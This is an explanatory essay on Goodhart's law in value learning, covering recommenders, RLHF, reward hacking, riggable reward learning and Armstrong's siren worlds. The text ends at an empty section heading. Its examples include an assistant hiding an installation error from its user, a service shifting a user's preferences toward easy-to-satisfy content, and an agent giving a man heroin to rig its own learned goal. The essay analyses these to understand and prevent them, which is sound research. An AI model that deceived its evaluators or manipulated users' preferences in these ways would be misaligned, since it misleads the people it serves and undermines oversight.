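# Goodhart's law and manipulation in systems that learn human values: why optimising a proxy favours targets that are easy to satisfy

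## How a system learns what people value, and where it can go wrong

In value learning, a machine infers what to aim for from evidence about people, such as their behaviour, choices, ratings or statements, instead of having a programmer specify the aim in advance. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees next, learn from clicks, and chatbots learn from people who compare their answers. Both act on a measurable stand-in for what people value. Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics, suggests that such a stand-in becomes less reliable once it is a target. One such problem arises only when a system learns from people, because it can make a high score easier to reach by deceiving them or changing what they want.

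Programmers turned to value learning because goals they wrote by hand kept failing. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual cycle. A designer writes a simple reward function that seems to fit the user's goals, the agent finds an easy behaviour that scores well but that the user never intended, and the designer adds conditions. The cycle then repeats. Learning the reward function from people offers a way out of this cycle, because a person can correct the function as exploits appear.

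### Three ways to learn from people

Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from behaviour. For example, a system might observe a driver's turns, speeds and stops, assume that she acts more or less sensibly towards some goal, and search for a reward function under which her choices make sense. The result depends heavily on the assumption that she acts sensibly. If she brakes late because she is tired, a system that treats every action as deliberate will infer that she likes braking late. More than one reward function will fit the same behaviour, so the designer has to add further assumptions to choose among them.

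Other systems learn from people's judgements. Developers show a person two answers from a language model and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a separate model, the reward model, to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Nobody has to state a goal or demonstrate a task, but raters can only reward what they notice, so they may prefer a confident answer with a well-hidden mistake to an honest answer that expresses doubt.

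Clicks and thumbs-up are by-products of use, so they are plentiful and easy to collect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes recommenders that use reinforcement learning, where the reward at each step is generally the user's engagement at that step, given in whatever state of mind she is in at the time. A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer works in much the same way, although pressing it takes a deliberate judgement that a click does not. These signals fall well short of a considered statement of what someone values, because people click both on things they are glad of and on things they regret a minute later, and the log records both clicks in the same way.

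V stands for true values, or what the people concerned actually value, and U stands for the proxy that the system optimises instead. U may be an inferred reward function, a reward model's score or a count of clicks. Using V assumes that there is a fixed fact about what a person values, which not everyone accepts.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist who served as chief adviser to the Bank of England, stated his law in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper and lists it as the first reference to the law. Goodhart claimed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (as worded in Steele, 1999, *What is Goodhart's Law?*).

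*Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person text that reads as Goodhart's own account, describes how central banks chose targets for controlling inflation in the early 1970s. Each bank tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen. Steele stresses that the regularities could have been real and still have depended on the institutions of the period in which economists collected the data. Institutions adapt, and McIntyre (2000) notes that banks can easily devise new types of financial asset.

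The popular wording is shorter, and it turns the tendency Goodhart described in statistical relationships into a flat rule about all measures: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Parker's glossary entry, *Goodhart’s Law*, credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). Hoskin had used nearly the same words a year earlier in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996).

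In 2004, Britain's National Health Service gave family doctors a financial incentive to meet its target that patients be able to see a doctor within 48 hours. Many practices responded by matching appointments to demand day by day, as intended, but many also cut the number of appointments that patients could book in advance, according to *Patient experience of access to primary care*. Patients then found it harder to see the doctor they preferred on the day that suited them. Here U was the share of patients who could see a doctor within two days, and V was something like seeing the right doctor at the right time. A practice could improve U by refusing to take bookings for the following week. Targets do not always fail, or fail entirely. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006) concludes that giving health service trusts star ratings seemed to have improved their performance,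 but leaves open how genuine the improvement was.

How far the proxy U diverges from the true value V depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly and how widely a process searches for options that score high on the proxy. In a simple model from Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), each possible state s has a true value V(s) and a proxy score U(s). A decision-maker who cannot act on V directly permits only those states in which U(s) ≥ c, for some threshold c. Raising c or widening the set of states to search increases the pressure. A video service that picks the better-rated of two videos applies very little pressure, and it will often choose the one the viewer would have chosen on reflection. If it instead searches ten million videos for the highest predicted click rate, it applies far more pressure and will reach strange cases in which a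 video's clicks have little to do with its worth.

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the intended goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four variants. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, explains informally that this happens because a proxy only partly describes the real goal, while an optimiser pursues the whole proxy, including the parts nobody wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, uses the term Goodhart's curse for the tendency of a search for high values of a proxy U to find places where U exceeds the true value V.

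### Learning first, or learning while acting

With a reward model, learning usually comes before optimising. People compare answers, and developers fit the reward model to those comparisons, freeze it, and then train the system to score highly on it. The system can still exploit mistakes in the frozen model, but it cannot alter the judgements that went into it, because they have already been recorded.

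A recommender that updates its estimate of a user after every click, and chooses the next video to earn more clicks, is learning and optimising at once. Each recommendation earns reward under the current estimate of what the user wants and also shapes the evidence for the next estimate. If the system maximises reward over time, it does best when that evidence points to a goal that makes reward easy to get. Human feedback then becomes, as Armstrong and colleagues put it, a target of optimisation in its own right. They mention an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and is indirectly rewarded when the user enters it correctly, which gives it an incentive to tell the user the password. This can happen with an ordinary user, though Armstrong and colleagues add that people's biases and inconsistencies give an agent plenty to exploit, even by accident. They call a learning process riggable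 if the agent's actions can shift the conclusion it should expect to reach about its goal.

In practice the two arrangements overlap. Developers who collect ratings of a model's answers, retrain it, release it and collect ratings again run the same loop slowly. The feedback is fixed within each round, but the answers people read in one round can affect how they rate answers in the next.

### The world, the report and the preference

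Suppose a video service recommends clips to one user, Nadia, who wants to learn the guitar. The service counts clicks and thumbs-up as success. It could get more of them from her in three different ways.

The service can change the world, which here means the videos Nadia gets and their results. It finds clear lessons at her level, she makes progress, and she clicks and approves because the lessons are good. U goes up because V has gone up, which is presumably what the designers intended.

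The service can change Nadia's report, meaning her judgement of what she received, without changing what she wants. Suppose it recommends a guitar lesson that promises to teach any song in a week. The teacher is charming and the last minute is thrilling, so Nadia presses thumbs-up, even though she has learned nothing. She still wants to learn the guitar, and she would take the thumbs-up back if a friend played her recordings of herself from before and after the lesson.

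The service can also change her preferences. Over several months it mixes in short clips of guitar stunts, which are plentiful and take no effort to watch. Her taste for them grows, her practice lapses, and eventually she wants stunts and no longer wants to learn at all. Her thumbs-up is now sincere and matches what she wants today, and the recordings would not make her take it back.

The false promise is a case of feedback gaming, in which the service gets good feedback it hasn't earned, whether or not the person's preferences change. The stunts produce a preference shift, which is a change in what she wants rather than a mistaken report of it. Both are forms of drift toward easy targets, in which the world, the feedback or the learned goal moves toward whatever makes the proxy easy to satisfy. Supplying stunt clips is easier than teaching someone the guitar, which is slow work. Carroll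 and colleagues, following earlier work by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, expect that any system that straightforwardly optimises for satisfying users' future preferences will tend to push those preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

Showing Nadia the facts is a fair test of whether her report was mistaken or her preference has changed, but it will not settle every case. She may have given up the guitar because the stunts led her to believe, quite possibly wrongly, that she has no talent. Carroll and colleagues combine preferences, beliefs and emotions in a single variable, the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what the system does. A log of clicks distinguishes even less, because the count rises whether the service teaches Nadia, fools her or changes what she wants.

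### Where influence becomes manipulation

Preferences change all the time, often because of other people. A good guitar teacher may leave a pupil loving music she could not stand a year before. A definition of manipulation therefore has to distinguish it from other kinds of influence, and researchers disagree about how. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four axes: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The incentive depends partly on the system's power. Because a system's reward usually depends on what people do, a system that can easily influence them will often have an incentive to do so, though one whose output barely affects anyone probably will not.

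Covertness is the criterion for manipulation with the most support. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) counts an AI system as manipulative when it secretly pushes a user's beliefs, feelings or decisions towards a goal the user cannot see. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) accept that "hidden influence" is the field's most influential definition, but object that the target of a guilt trip may see exactly what is happening and still feel the pull. They conclude that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but backfires in some cases.

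Intention is even harder to identify in a machine. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman cite a definition under which a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. That definition would excuse a system that manipulates people incidentally. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests considering the intentions of the designers, the product or the user instead, or dropping intention and asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law. Its example is a platform whose features keep people there when they do not want to stay. Missing an evening's laundry because of it is trivial, but the lost time can add up to years.

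A workable definition can borrow from these without settling the dispute. A system manipulates a person when it changes what she believes, feels, wants or reports in a way that raises its score and bypasses her own judgement, usually because she cannot see what is going on. This does not require intention, since a blind search for high scores could find the "any song in a week" lesson without any plan to deceive. It does not require harm either, so harm can remain a separate question. The phrase "bypasses her own judgement" is deliberately vague, because the boundary between manipulation and acceptable influence is itself unclear. Asking Nadia does not settle where that boundary lies, because she might have been appalled before the stunts at what the service was going to do to her, yet she is content afterwards.

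### Does Goodhart's law explain the drift?

When the false promise earns a thumbs-up, U no longer matches V, much as Goodhart's law predicts. The stunts are harder to explain this way, because Nadia's thumbs-up still matches what she wants, but what she wants has changed. There are four possible answers to whether Goodhart's law explains all of the drift toward easy targets or only part of it. The first is that the drift comes from errors in the proxy, which a hard enough search will find and exploit. The second is that it comes from control over the learning process, because a system that can influence how it learns its goal will steer toward a goal that is easy to achieve. The third, more radical answer is that there is no fixed V for a proxy to miss, because people's values change and the system is one of the things that change them. The fourth is that optimising a proxy does harm only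 under certain conditions, so the law by itself predicts rather little unless those conditions are specified.

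## The view that errors in the proxy are the cause

On this view, manipulation is one of many ways a proxy can be wrong. Some options that score higher than they deserve deceive the person who gives the scores or change what she wants. But a search for high scores favours overrated options even when there is nobody to manipulate.

### The optimizer's curse

An analyst choosing between several projects will usually estimate the value of each and pick the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that she should expect the project she picks to be worth less than she estimated. Even if her estimates are right on average, some are too high and some too low, and she is more likely to pick a project if she has overestimated its value.

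Their simplest example, quoted in the EA Forum's entry *Optimizer’s curse*, has three options, each worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who chooses that option expects 0.85 on average but receives zero. With thirty options, the highest estimate would average about two.

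The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the option that looks best is then more often the one that is best. In a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007, when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When they lie three standard deviations apart, the disappointment is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. The original paper had given disappointments of 0.22 and 0.00, so the effect fades more slowly than it reported.

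As the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the curse makes a naive estimate of the result too optimistic, but it doesn't make the decision a bad one. If all three estimates are equally uncertain, picking the highest is still the best the analyst can do.

An example from Yudkowsky shows how the decision itself can go wrong. Five options are worth 10 each, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 2. Another five are worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. The highest of five random draws is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate will be about 10 + 1.16 × 2 ≈ 12 among the good options and about −20 + 1.16 × 100 ≈ 96 among the bad ones.

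A good option wins only if all five bad options score below about 12, which is 0.32 standard deviations above their true value. Each does so with a probability of about 0.63, so the probability that all five do is about 0.63⁵, or 0.10. A bad option therefore wins about 90% of the time. On average, the winner appears to be worth about 99, but its true value is about −17.

Searching more options makes the result worse. A bad option wins about 38% of the time when there is one option of each kind, and almost always when there are fifty of each. More options give more chances for a large overestimate, even though the options are no worse and the estimates no less accurate.

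Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior expectation of what options are usually worth and adjusts each estimate towards it, adjusting the noisier ones more. Suppose she expects values to centre on zero with a standard deviation of 20. The estimate of 96 then shrinks to about 4, while the estimate of 12 hardly changes, so she chooses the good option. This works if she knows which estimates are noisy. If she has badly underestimated the noise in a few of them, a search over many options will probably favour those few. The same concern applies to proposals to make a machine uncertain about human values.

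### Goodhart's curse and the four variants

Goodhart's curse is the same effect with U in place of the analyst's estimates and V in place of the projects' real worth. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* quotes Yudkowsky's definition, in which the optimiser pursues U "neutrally", without regard to the gap between U and V.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply the same division to language models trained on human feedback.

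The regressional variant is the optimizer's curse in its plainest form, where the proxy equals the true value plus noise. Suppose a rater marks some answers generously because she has just had lunch. A search for the highest-rated answers will pick up good answers and also answers from after lunch. If quality and noise are independent and both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), Gao and colleagues show that the expected true value rises with the proxy at the rate

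Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance, or the standard deviation squared. If quality and noise vary equally, half of any apparent gain is real. More pressure on the proxy still improves the true value, only by less than it seems to.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Longer answers may be better among those that raters have seen, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The language model then writes answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer helps. *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse* gives a numerical example. Let U be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, and let V equal U except at 1,000, where V is 0. The correlation between them is about 0.99, but choosing the highest U gives a V of 0, the lowest possible value.

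*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat, since Bayesian reasoning deals with it, and the extremal kind "especially scary" because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. Gao and colleagues found signs of the extremal kind when they optimised language models against reward models, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The larger model's score rose at first and then fell. With normally distributed noise alone, it would have kept rising, and they expect that extremal effects mainly caused the fall.

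The causal variant arises when someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected with it, without advancing the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In the case Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, the optimiser sets the measure directly and changes nothing else. Their example is a teacher who changes her pupils' marks. Flattering a rater works the same way, because it raises the mark without improving the answer.

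The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a cobra effect, in which a regulator rewards others for improving a measure and they improve it in a way the regulator had not considered. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and found that people had begun to breed them. Developers who reward a language model for high ratings are in the same position as the officials if the model learns to hide its mistakes from raters. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because they judged the models of 2022 too weak for such strategies, but they warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

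All four variants can raise a score without raising the value, but some describe manipulation better than others. Regressional error covers an answer that fools a rater by luck. Extremal error covers a search that reaches answers too long or too technical for any rater to check. Actively deceiving the evaluator fits the causal and adversarial variants much better, and which of the two applies depends on who counts as the optimiser. Deceiving Nadia is metric manipulation if the optimiser is the video service, but a cobra effect if the optimiser is the company that built the service and the service is a separate agent with an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant make this distinction about the teacher, whose case changes if she is an employee and not the person in charge. The boundary is not firm, and in a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* Manheim accepts that the adversarial variant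 was less clear than the others and needed more work.

This view works less well when the system changes the evaluator's preferences. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the goal V is a fixed function of the state of the world. Nadia's new taste for guitar stunts counts as an error in the proxy only if V is fixed at what she wanted when she started. By that standard, the service has manipulated the metric by changing the person who produces it.

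### From error to manipulation

Most errors in a proxy have nothing to do with manipulation. A reward model that overrates long answers is wrong about answers, and nobody's mind has changed. To get from errors in general to manipulation in particular, the argument needs four premises:

1. The score that the system maximises passes through human judgement.
2. By deceiving or altering the judge, a system can score far more than the outcome deserves.
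3. A wide enough search for high scores will select such outcomes.
4. Deceiving or altering the judge can cost less than delivering what she values.

In any system that learns from ratings or clicks, the score passes through human judgement by design. Gao and colleagues distinguish the gap between the reward model and the labels people gave from the gap between those labels and what people actually intended. Their example of a gap between labels and intent is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) explain in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that the hand did this by moving between the camera and the ball. Gao and colleagues measured only the gap between the reward model and the labels. Manipulation of people belongs in the gap between labels and intent, so their curves provide little evidence of how common it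 is.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of the gap between labels and intent. The system acts on the true state of the world, s, but the person who judges it sees only an observation, o, and forms a belief about which states might lie behind it. Her feedback reflects the reward she expects under that belief. Write G(s) for the true total reward of a sequence of states and G_obs(s) for what that sequence seems to be worth from where she sits. The overestimation error is then

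E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)).

In their example, an AI assistant installs software for a user. The installation fails with an error message, which the assistant can hide from the user by redirecting it. A screen without errors might mean that the installation worked, that the assistant did nothing or that it hid the failure. If the user tends to take a clean screen as a sign of success, she will prefer the run with the hidden error, and the assistant learns to hide errors.

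Lang and colleagues prove that under ordinary training from human feedback, the optimal policy (rule for choosing actions) is the one that maximises how good things look to the person. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation, and the result holds even with unlimited comparisons. Collecting more ratings from people who can't see the hidden error will therefore not correct the mistake, though it would reduce the effect of a rater's random moods.

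They also prove that when such a policy is worse than the truly best one, it must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the person overestimate it by more. In overjustification, it accepts a worse result to stop her from underestimating it, as when the assistant fills the screen with needless logs to prove how hard it has worked. Only deceptive inflation is manipulation in the usual sense, because an assistant that overjustifies itself may be telling the truth.

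The proof applies when a system deceives the judge but not when it changes what the judge values, because Lang and colleagues assume a single person whose reward function stays fixed. The argument extends to a changed judge only by analogy, treating Nadia's later delight as overstating the value of the stunts, much as hiding an error message makes an installation look better than it is.

A search is more likely to select such outcomes when the errors in their estimates are large compared with the errors elsewhere. Manipulative options resemble the five bad ones in Yudkowsky's example, whose estimates were so unreliable that one of them nearly always won. They may be worse, because a successful deception always raises an option's estimate, while a random error is as likely to lower it as to raise it. A blind search can find them, as in the "any song in a week" lesson.

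The premise that manipulation takes less effort than doing the task is empirical, and no theorem about errors can establish it. It is easy to believe in the assistant's case, since redirecting a message takes one short command and repairing a failed installation may take hours. It is also plausible in Nadia's, because learning the guitar takes months. Elsewhere it looks doubtful, since in some tasks the easiest way to appear to have done the job is to do it well. A false claim may need further false claims to support it, and deception takes more effort when a person can easily check the result, for instance by running a piece of code.

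The resources an option requires matter most when the score has a ceiling. A thumbs-up for an honest lesson counts as much as a thumbs-up for a false promise, so the count alone gives the service no reason to prefer the false promise. A service with limited resources will still drift towards the false promise if it takes fewer resources to supply. When the score has no ceiling, as with hours watched, the manipulative option may win because it scores higher, even if it requires more resources.

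### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, first author of *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describes an extreme case of this search in a thought experiment. People have built a superintelligent AI that is secretly malicious, and they allow it only to design possible future worlds and show them to human inspectors. Any world the inspectors approve comes about exactly as shown. The AI cannot lie about how to bring a world about, but it can choose which worlds to show. It will look for what Armstrong calls a siren world, one that seems irresistibly attractive but hides terrible suffering in its details. The inspectors' criteria are bound to be much simpler than a whole future, which leaves the AI plenty of room to hide the suffering.

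Armstrong then removes the AI from the scenario. If the AI could have designed a siren world, that world is already among the possible ones, so anyone who searched all possible worlds for the one inspectors like best could find it without a malicious designer. This matters for the proxy-error view because the deception then comes from the search itself rather than from an agent's intentions.

One objection is that good worlds should be more common than siren worlds, because a siren world has to contain both the suffering and the machinery that conceals it, and it is probably easier to be happy than to pretend to be. Armstrong largely grants this, and answers with a weaker notion, the marketing world, which hides nothing in particular but is optimised to win the inspectors' approval. He imagines two superintelligences competing for the higher score on a scale of apparent happiness. One looks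 after happy people who live independently, and the other controls lifelike puppets that it can make do anything or appear to feel anything. The second will probably score higher, because happy people do not spend their days proving to an observer that they are happy.

Extra checks do not remove the problem. If an automatic test screens the worlds before a person looks at them, the search favours worlds that both pass the test and appeal to the person. A narrower search helps. Armstrong gives the example of 25 yes-or-no decisions about the future, which allow about 33 million worlds. He thinks so few worlds are unlikely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions hands control to a system that is itself optimising for approval.

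The thought experiment shows that a world can look wonderful and be terrible. This makes it plausible that the best-looking world is a bad one, but does not prove it. For that to be true, the last improvements in appearance must require giving up something that people care about. They do in the puppet example, because total control improves the display but leaves no independent people. If looking good and being good required different resources, the same world could be best on both measures.

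### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues asked a stricter question, namely when optimising a proxy could ever make matters worse. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under a policy π, and let J₂(π) be the expected total of the proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

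J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true score. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and moving to a policy with a higher proxy score can never lower the true score.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it will never prefer a plan that leaves her worse off. If she rewards it for the attic alone, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Small differences in value can also matter. A proxy that counts every room as 1 is unhackable when the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, but hackable when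 the kitchen is worth 3. The robot would then prefer cleaning the attic and the bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen alone.

Those cases involve only eight possible plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. But over the set of all policies, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, or if both rank every policy identically.

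The reasoning is simplest for an agent that may toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which policy to follow throughout. Suppose the proxy never reverses the true ranking, and neither reward is constant. Take one policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both, and mix them by playing the best with probability λ. By each reward, any other policy is exactly as good as some mixture. Suppose a policy equals the mixture with λ = 0.6 by the true reward and the one with λ = 0.4 by the proxy. The mixture with λ = 0.5 is then worse than this policy by the true reward but better by the proxy, so the proxy reverses their true ranking. To avoid such reversals, the two values of λ must agree for every policy, which means that the two rewards give the same ranking. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose each action based only on the current state, and show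 that it still holds among nearly optimal policies.

No reward model will match a person's ranking of every possible policy, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". But they stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the ranking of a single pair of policies, however small the resulting loss and however unlikely training is to reach them. The definition also counts reversals that designers need not worry about, in which a policy with a low proxy score would do great good. Their example is a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

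The theorem is not specifically about manipulation either. It shows that some reversed pair exists, but that pair may concern rooms, driving routes or the length of an answer. To conclude that optimisation favours deceiving or altering the evaluator, one still needs the premises about judgement, search and effort.

### When a harder search still helps

Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. He gave a counterexample in which the proxy and the true value follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, and only the proxy is visible. Choosing the option with the highest proxy score is then the best strategy, however many options there are.

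Suppose the correlation between the proxy and the true value is 0.5. The expected true value is then half the proxy score, with both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The best-scoring of a million options will have a proxy score of about 4.9 and an expected true value of about 2.4, which is still better than about 99% of all options. Anyone who took the score at face value would expect 4.9 and be disappointed, which is the optimizer's curse. But the search has done no harm, and searching two million options would do slightly better.

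*The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse* shows that a small change in the assumptions can make the reassuring result fail. In its example, U and V still follow a correlated normal distribution, but some combinations are impossible, so every option lies inside a circle, with U² + V² below some limit. A moderate search still finds options that are good on both measures. A very large search ends up near the edge of the circle where U is highest, and V is close to zero there. Someone who studied a thousand ordinary options would see the same correlation with or without the circle, and would have no warning of what a search through billions would find. The result can also fail if extreme errors are much more common than they would be in a normal distribution.

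Yudkowsky's account also suggests that optimising a proxy goes wrong if the proxy has many peaks and the highest of them lies far from anything people value. Suppose a machine maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness, and it fills the world with tiny molecular smiling faces. There are then a great many smiles and no happiness. A machine that maximised true human happiness would produce more smiles than there are now, but only a minute fraction of the possible number, because happiness is a fairly good way to get smiles, though nowhere near the best.

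Yudkowsky's ten options and his normal distribution are therefore consistent. In the normal case, the error has the same spread for every option, so a high score is always a good sign. Among the ten options, the bad ones have much larger errors, so a very high score is a bad sign. If the service misjudged honest guitar lessons and false promises equally badly, Nadia would do best to watch whatever it ranked first. The argument that errors in the proxy cause manipulation holds only if the false promises have larger upward errors, which depends on how much she can check before she presses thumbs-up.

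## The view that control over the learning process is the cause

Suppose Nadia never misjudges a video and presses thumbs-up only when she means it. The video service can still influence what it learns about her, because it chooses the videos she responds to. If it predicts that it will conclude she likes whichever kind it shows her, stunts or lessons, it can steer towards the preference that is easier to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the drift towards easy targets to this kind of control. Their account covers systems that learn a goal while pursuing it.

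### A rule for reaching a goal

Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that takes n actions and receives an observation after each one. The complete record is a history,

h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ.

A reward function R gives every complete history a number. A reward-learning process, written ρ, is a rule that takes a complete history and gives each reward function a probability:

P(R | h, ρ).

For example, the rule might give "recommend lessons" a probability of 0.9 after a history in which the user clicks on nine lessons out of ten. The definition is broad enough to cover both careful statistical inference and an agent that writes down a goal, reads it back and adopts it. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), a post that introduces the paper, acknowledges that many people would not call the second case learning.

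The agent starts with a prior ξ, which gives a probability to each way the environment might behave. It knows the rule ρ, and it rates each policy π by the goal it expects to hold at the end:

value(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

For every history that the policy might produce, the agent works out which goal it would then hold and scores the whole history by that goal, including the actions that shaped the goal. An agent that plans this way has a reason to prefer goals that are easy to satisfy.

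### The child who asks a parent

In the paper's main example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever answer that parent gives. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child earns 10 with the banker goal and 1 with the doctor goal, whichever parent gave the answer. The example keeps the learning rule fixed and varies only the child's prior beliefs about the parents, which determine whether the child can control the outcome.

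Suppose first that the parents always agree, with an even chance that both would say banker and an even chance that both would say doctor. The child expects 5.5 from asking either parent and can do nothing to improve on it. Armstrong and colleagues call this process uninfluenceable, because a fact about the environment fixes the goal and the agent can only discover it. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns goals to environments μ, so that

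P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

The history changes the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. It never changes which goal belongs to which environment.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. Asking the mother leads to 10 and asking the father leads to 1, so the child asks the mother. This process is riggable. To define the term, Armstrong and colleagues take the average of the reward functions that the rule might select after a history, weighted by their probabilities:

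e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R.

A process is unriggable if, for every history so far, h′, the expected value of this average,

Σ_h P(h | h′, π, ξ) e(h),

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable. Here the sum equals the banker reward function if the child asks the mother and the doctor reward function if the child asks the father. The child is hardly learning anything, since choosing a parent amounts to choosing a career.

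*Learning and manipulating learning* links unriggability to conservation of expected evidence, the principle that nobody can expect new evidence to shift their beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose an agent's goal depends on how a tossed coin has landed, and the agent considers both goals equally likely. Looking at the coin would make it certain of one goal, but it can't predict which, so its average expectation beforehand is the same whether or not it looks. But if the agent can turn the coin over to show heads, it knows in advance what it will conclude, and the process is riggable.

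In the third version of the example, the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely. Each parent is as likely to say banker as doctor, so the choice of parent makes no difference on average and the process is unriggable. The child can still influence it. In the world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child becomes certain of the banker goal by asking the mother, or of the doctor goal by asking the father. An uninfluenceable process would assign this world the same goal whichever parent the child asked, but no single goal fits both outcomes.

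### Accepting a loss under every goal

Armstrong and colleagues return to the case in which the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". They add a penalty of 1, under both goals, for asking the mother.

| Choice | Worth under the banker goal | Worth under the doctor goal | Goal the child adopts | Reward the child expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
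| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either goal. The child asks the mother anyway because it compares 9 under the banker goal with 1 under the doctor goal, so the gain from an easier goal outweighs the penalty of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this if another policy is guaranteed to do better according to every reward function the process might select. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the best policy to sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the reward functions but keeps the structure of the learning rule, so the same histories lead to the corresponding new reward functions.

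A riggable process may not cause a sacrifice until the reward functions are relabelled. In the original example, the child loses nothing under either goal by asking the mother. Relabelling the rewards by subtracting 1 from both functions whenever the child asks her produces the sacrifice. The theorem therefore shows that the learning rule does not prevent an agent with a riggable process from acting against all its possible goals, but not that every such agent will do so. Whether one does depends on the rewards.

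In a comment on the post *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Rohin Shah gives an example in which designers have set the rewards so that asking someone whether to do something always scores higher than doing it without asking. The agent can ask a man whether to give him heroin, or it can give it to him without asking. If it gives him the drug, it will see his ecstasy and conclude that giving it was worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, he will refuse, and it will conclude that giving is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking scores higher under both conclusions, but the agent compares the 5 it would get for giving with the 1 it would get for asking, so it gives him the heroin.

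Shah found it odd that the agent knows how its own action will change its conclusion. An ideal statistical learner that could foresee its conclusion would have reached it already. But he thought the result would probably survive if the agent could only assign probabilities to how its conclusion would change. Ordinary software could easily have the same fault. A recommender might treat each click on a stunt as evidence that Nadia likes stunts, without accounting for how little else it had shown her. It could then predict what it would learn from next week's recommendations, and choose them accordingly.

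### Reversing the goal in a chess game

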